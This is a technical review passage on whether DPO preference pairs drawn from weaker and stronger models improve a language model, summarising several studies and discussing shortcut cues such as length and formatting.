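Geng and colleagues made preference data from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and trained Tülu on each. Larger differences in quality within a pair helped only up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Pairs helped less than expected when the better response came from a model much weaker than Tülu. Training Tülu to prefer a 72B model's responses to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse, and both responses became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid responses better than its own.

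*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the better response matters most. In its experiments, changing the quality of the worse responses made little difference, while improving the better ones helped even when the quality gap between the two stayed the same. Geng and colleagues found that improving the better response further helped little once it was about as good as the model's own.

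The most direct contrary evidence comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset built from many models' responses and a judge's rankings, and rewrote it using one larger and one smaller model. The small model OLMo2-1B gained 4.80 points on average when trained on the original data, but lost 0.14 when trained on the rewritten versions, averaged over several pairs of models. In a similar test on six other models, the rewritten data lowered the scores of three.

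They blame shortcuts. If one model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the other in 30 per cent, a learner can guess which response ranks higher from the bullet points alone. Its accuracy is

½ + ½ × |0.80 − 0.30| = 75 per cent

Length and formatting can reveal which response is better, and more data from the same two models won't weaken these clues. In the rewritten data, Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82 per cent of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone identified the better response perfectly on a set of mathematics problems. Curci and colleagues did not remove these clues and retrain, so they have not shown that the clues caused the poor results. But when they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, average scores improved for three of the four models they trained.

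This conflicts with a result from Geng and colleagues, who used much the same recipe on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0. The studies differed in model size, response generator and loss function, and nobody has yet determined which of these matters.

Other tests mostly support the hypothesis but show that it is hard to predict when it will hold. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen3-8B with seven pairs of weaker models, three for reasoning and four for information search. Pairs from two other families of search models failed, and one lowered the score by 1.3 points. In the search tasks, DPO also reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 per cent, until the researchers switched to a loss with a cloning term.

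Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a weaker model's reasoning harmed it, whereas training it to prefer that reasoning to a still weaker model's worked about as well as using checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones also produced a small gain on mathematics, so the model must have learned something from those pairs other than which answer was correct.

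Developers have still used the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes a stage at which training the model further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but pairing the same reasoning with the output of a much smaller 0.6B model produced useful preference data. After this stage, the 7B model's score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark and fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on a mathematics benchmark.

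None of these pairs contained a human correction, though Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits of weak outputs as a future source. Amazon's post-edits are similar to such edits, and training on them with plain DPO produced no gain. This may be because a draft and its edit share most of their text, so they differ less than two separate responses would.

The shortcut problem could also affect corrections. A log of one person's edits to one model's responses compares text from two fixed sources, so any habit of that person, such as deleting greetings, will help to predict which version ranks higher. Curci and colleagues' calculation assumes that the two responses were written independently, so it doesn't apply exactly to edits. A personal assistant may need to learn the habit, but for a model that serves everyone, it is one editor's taste, and corrections from many people would dilute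 it.
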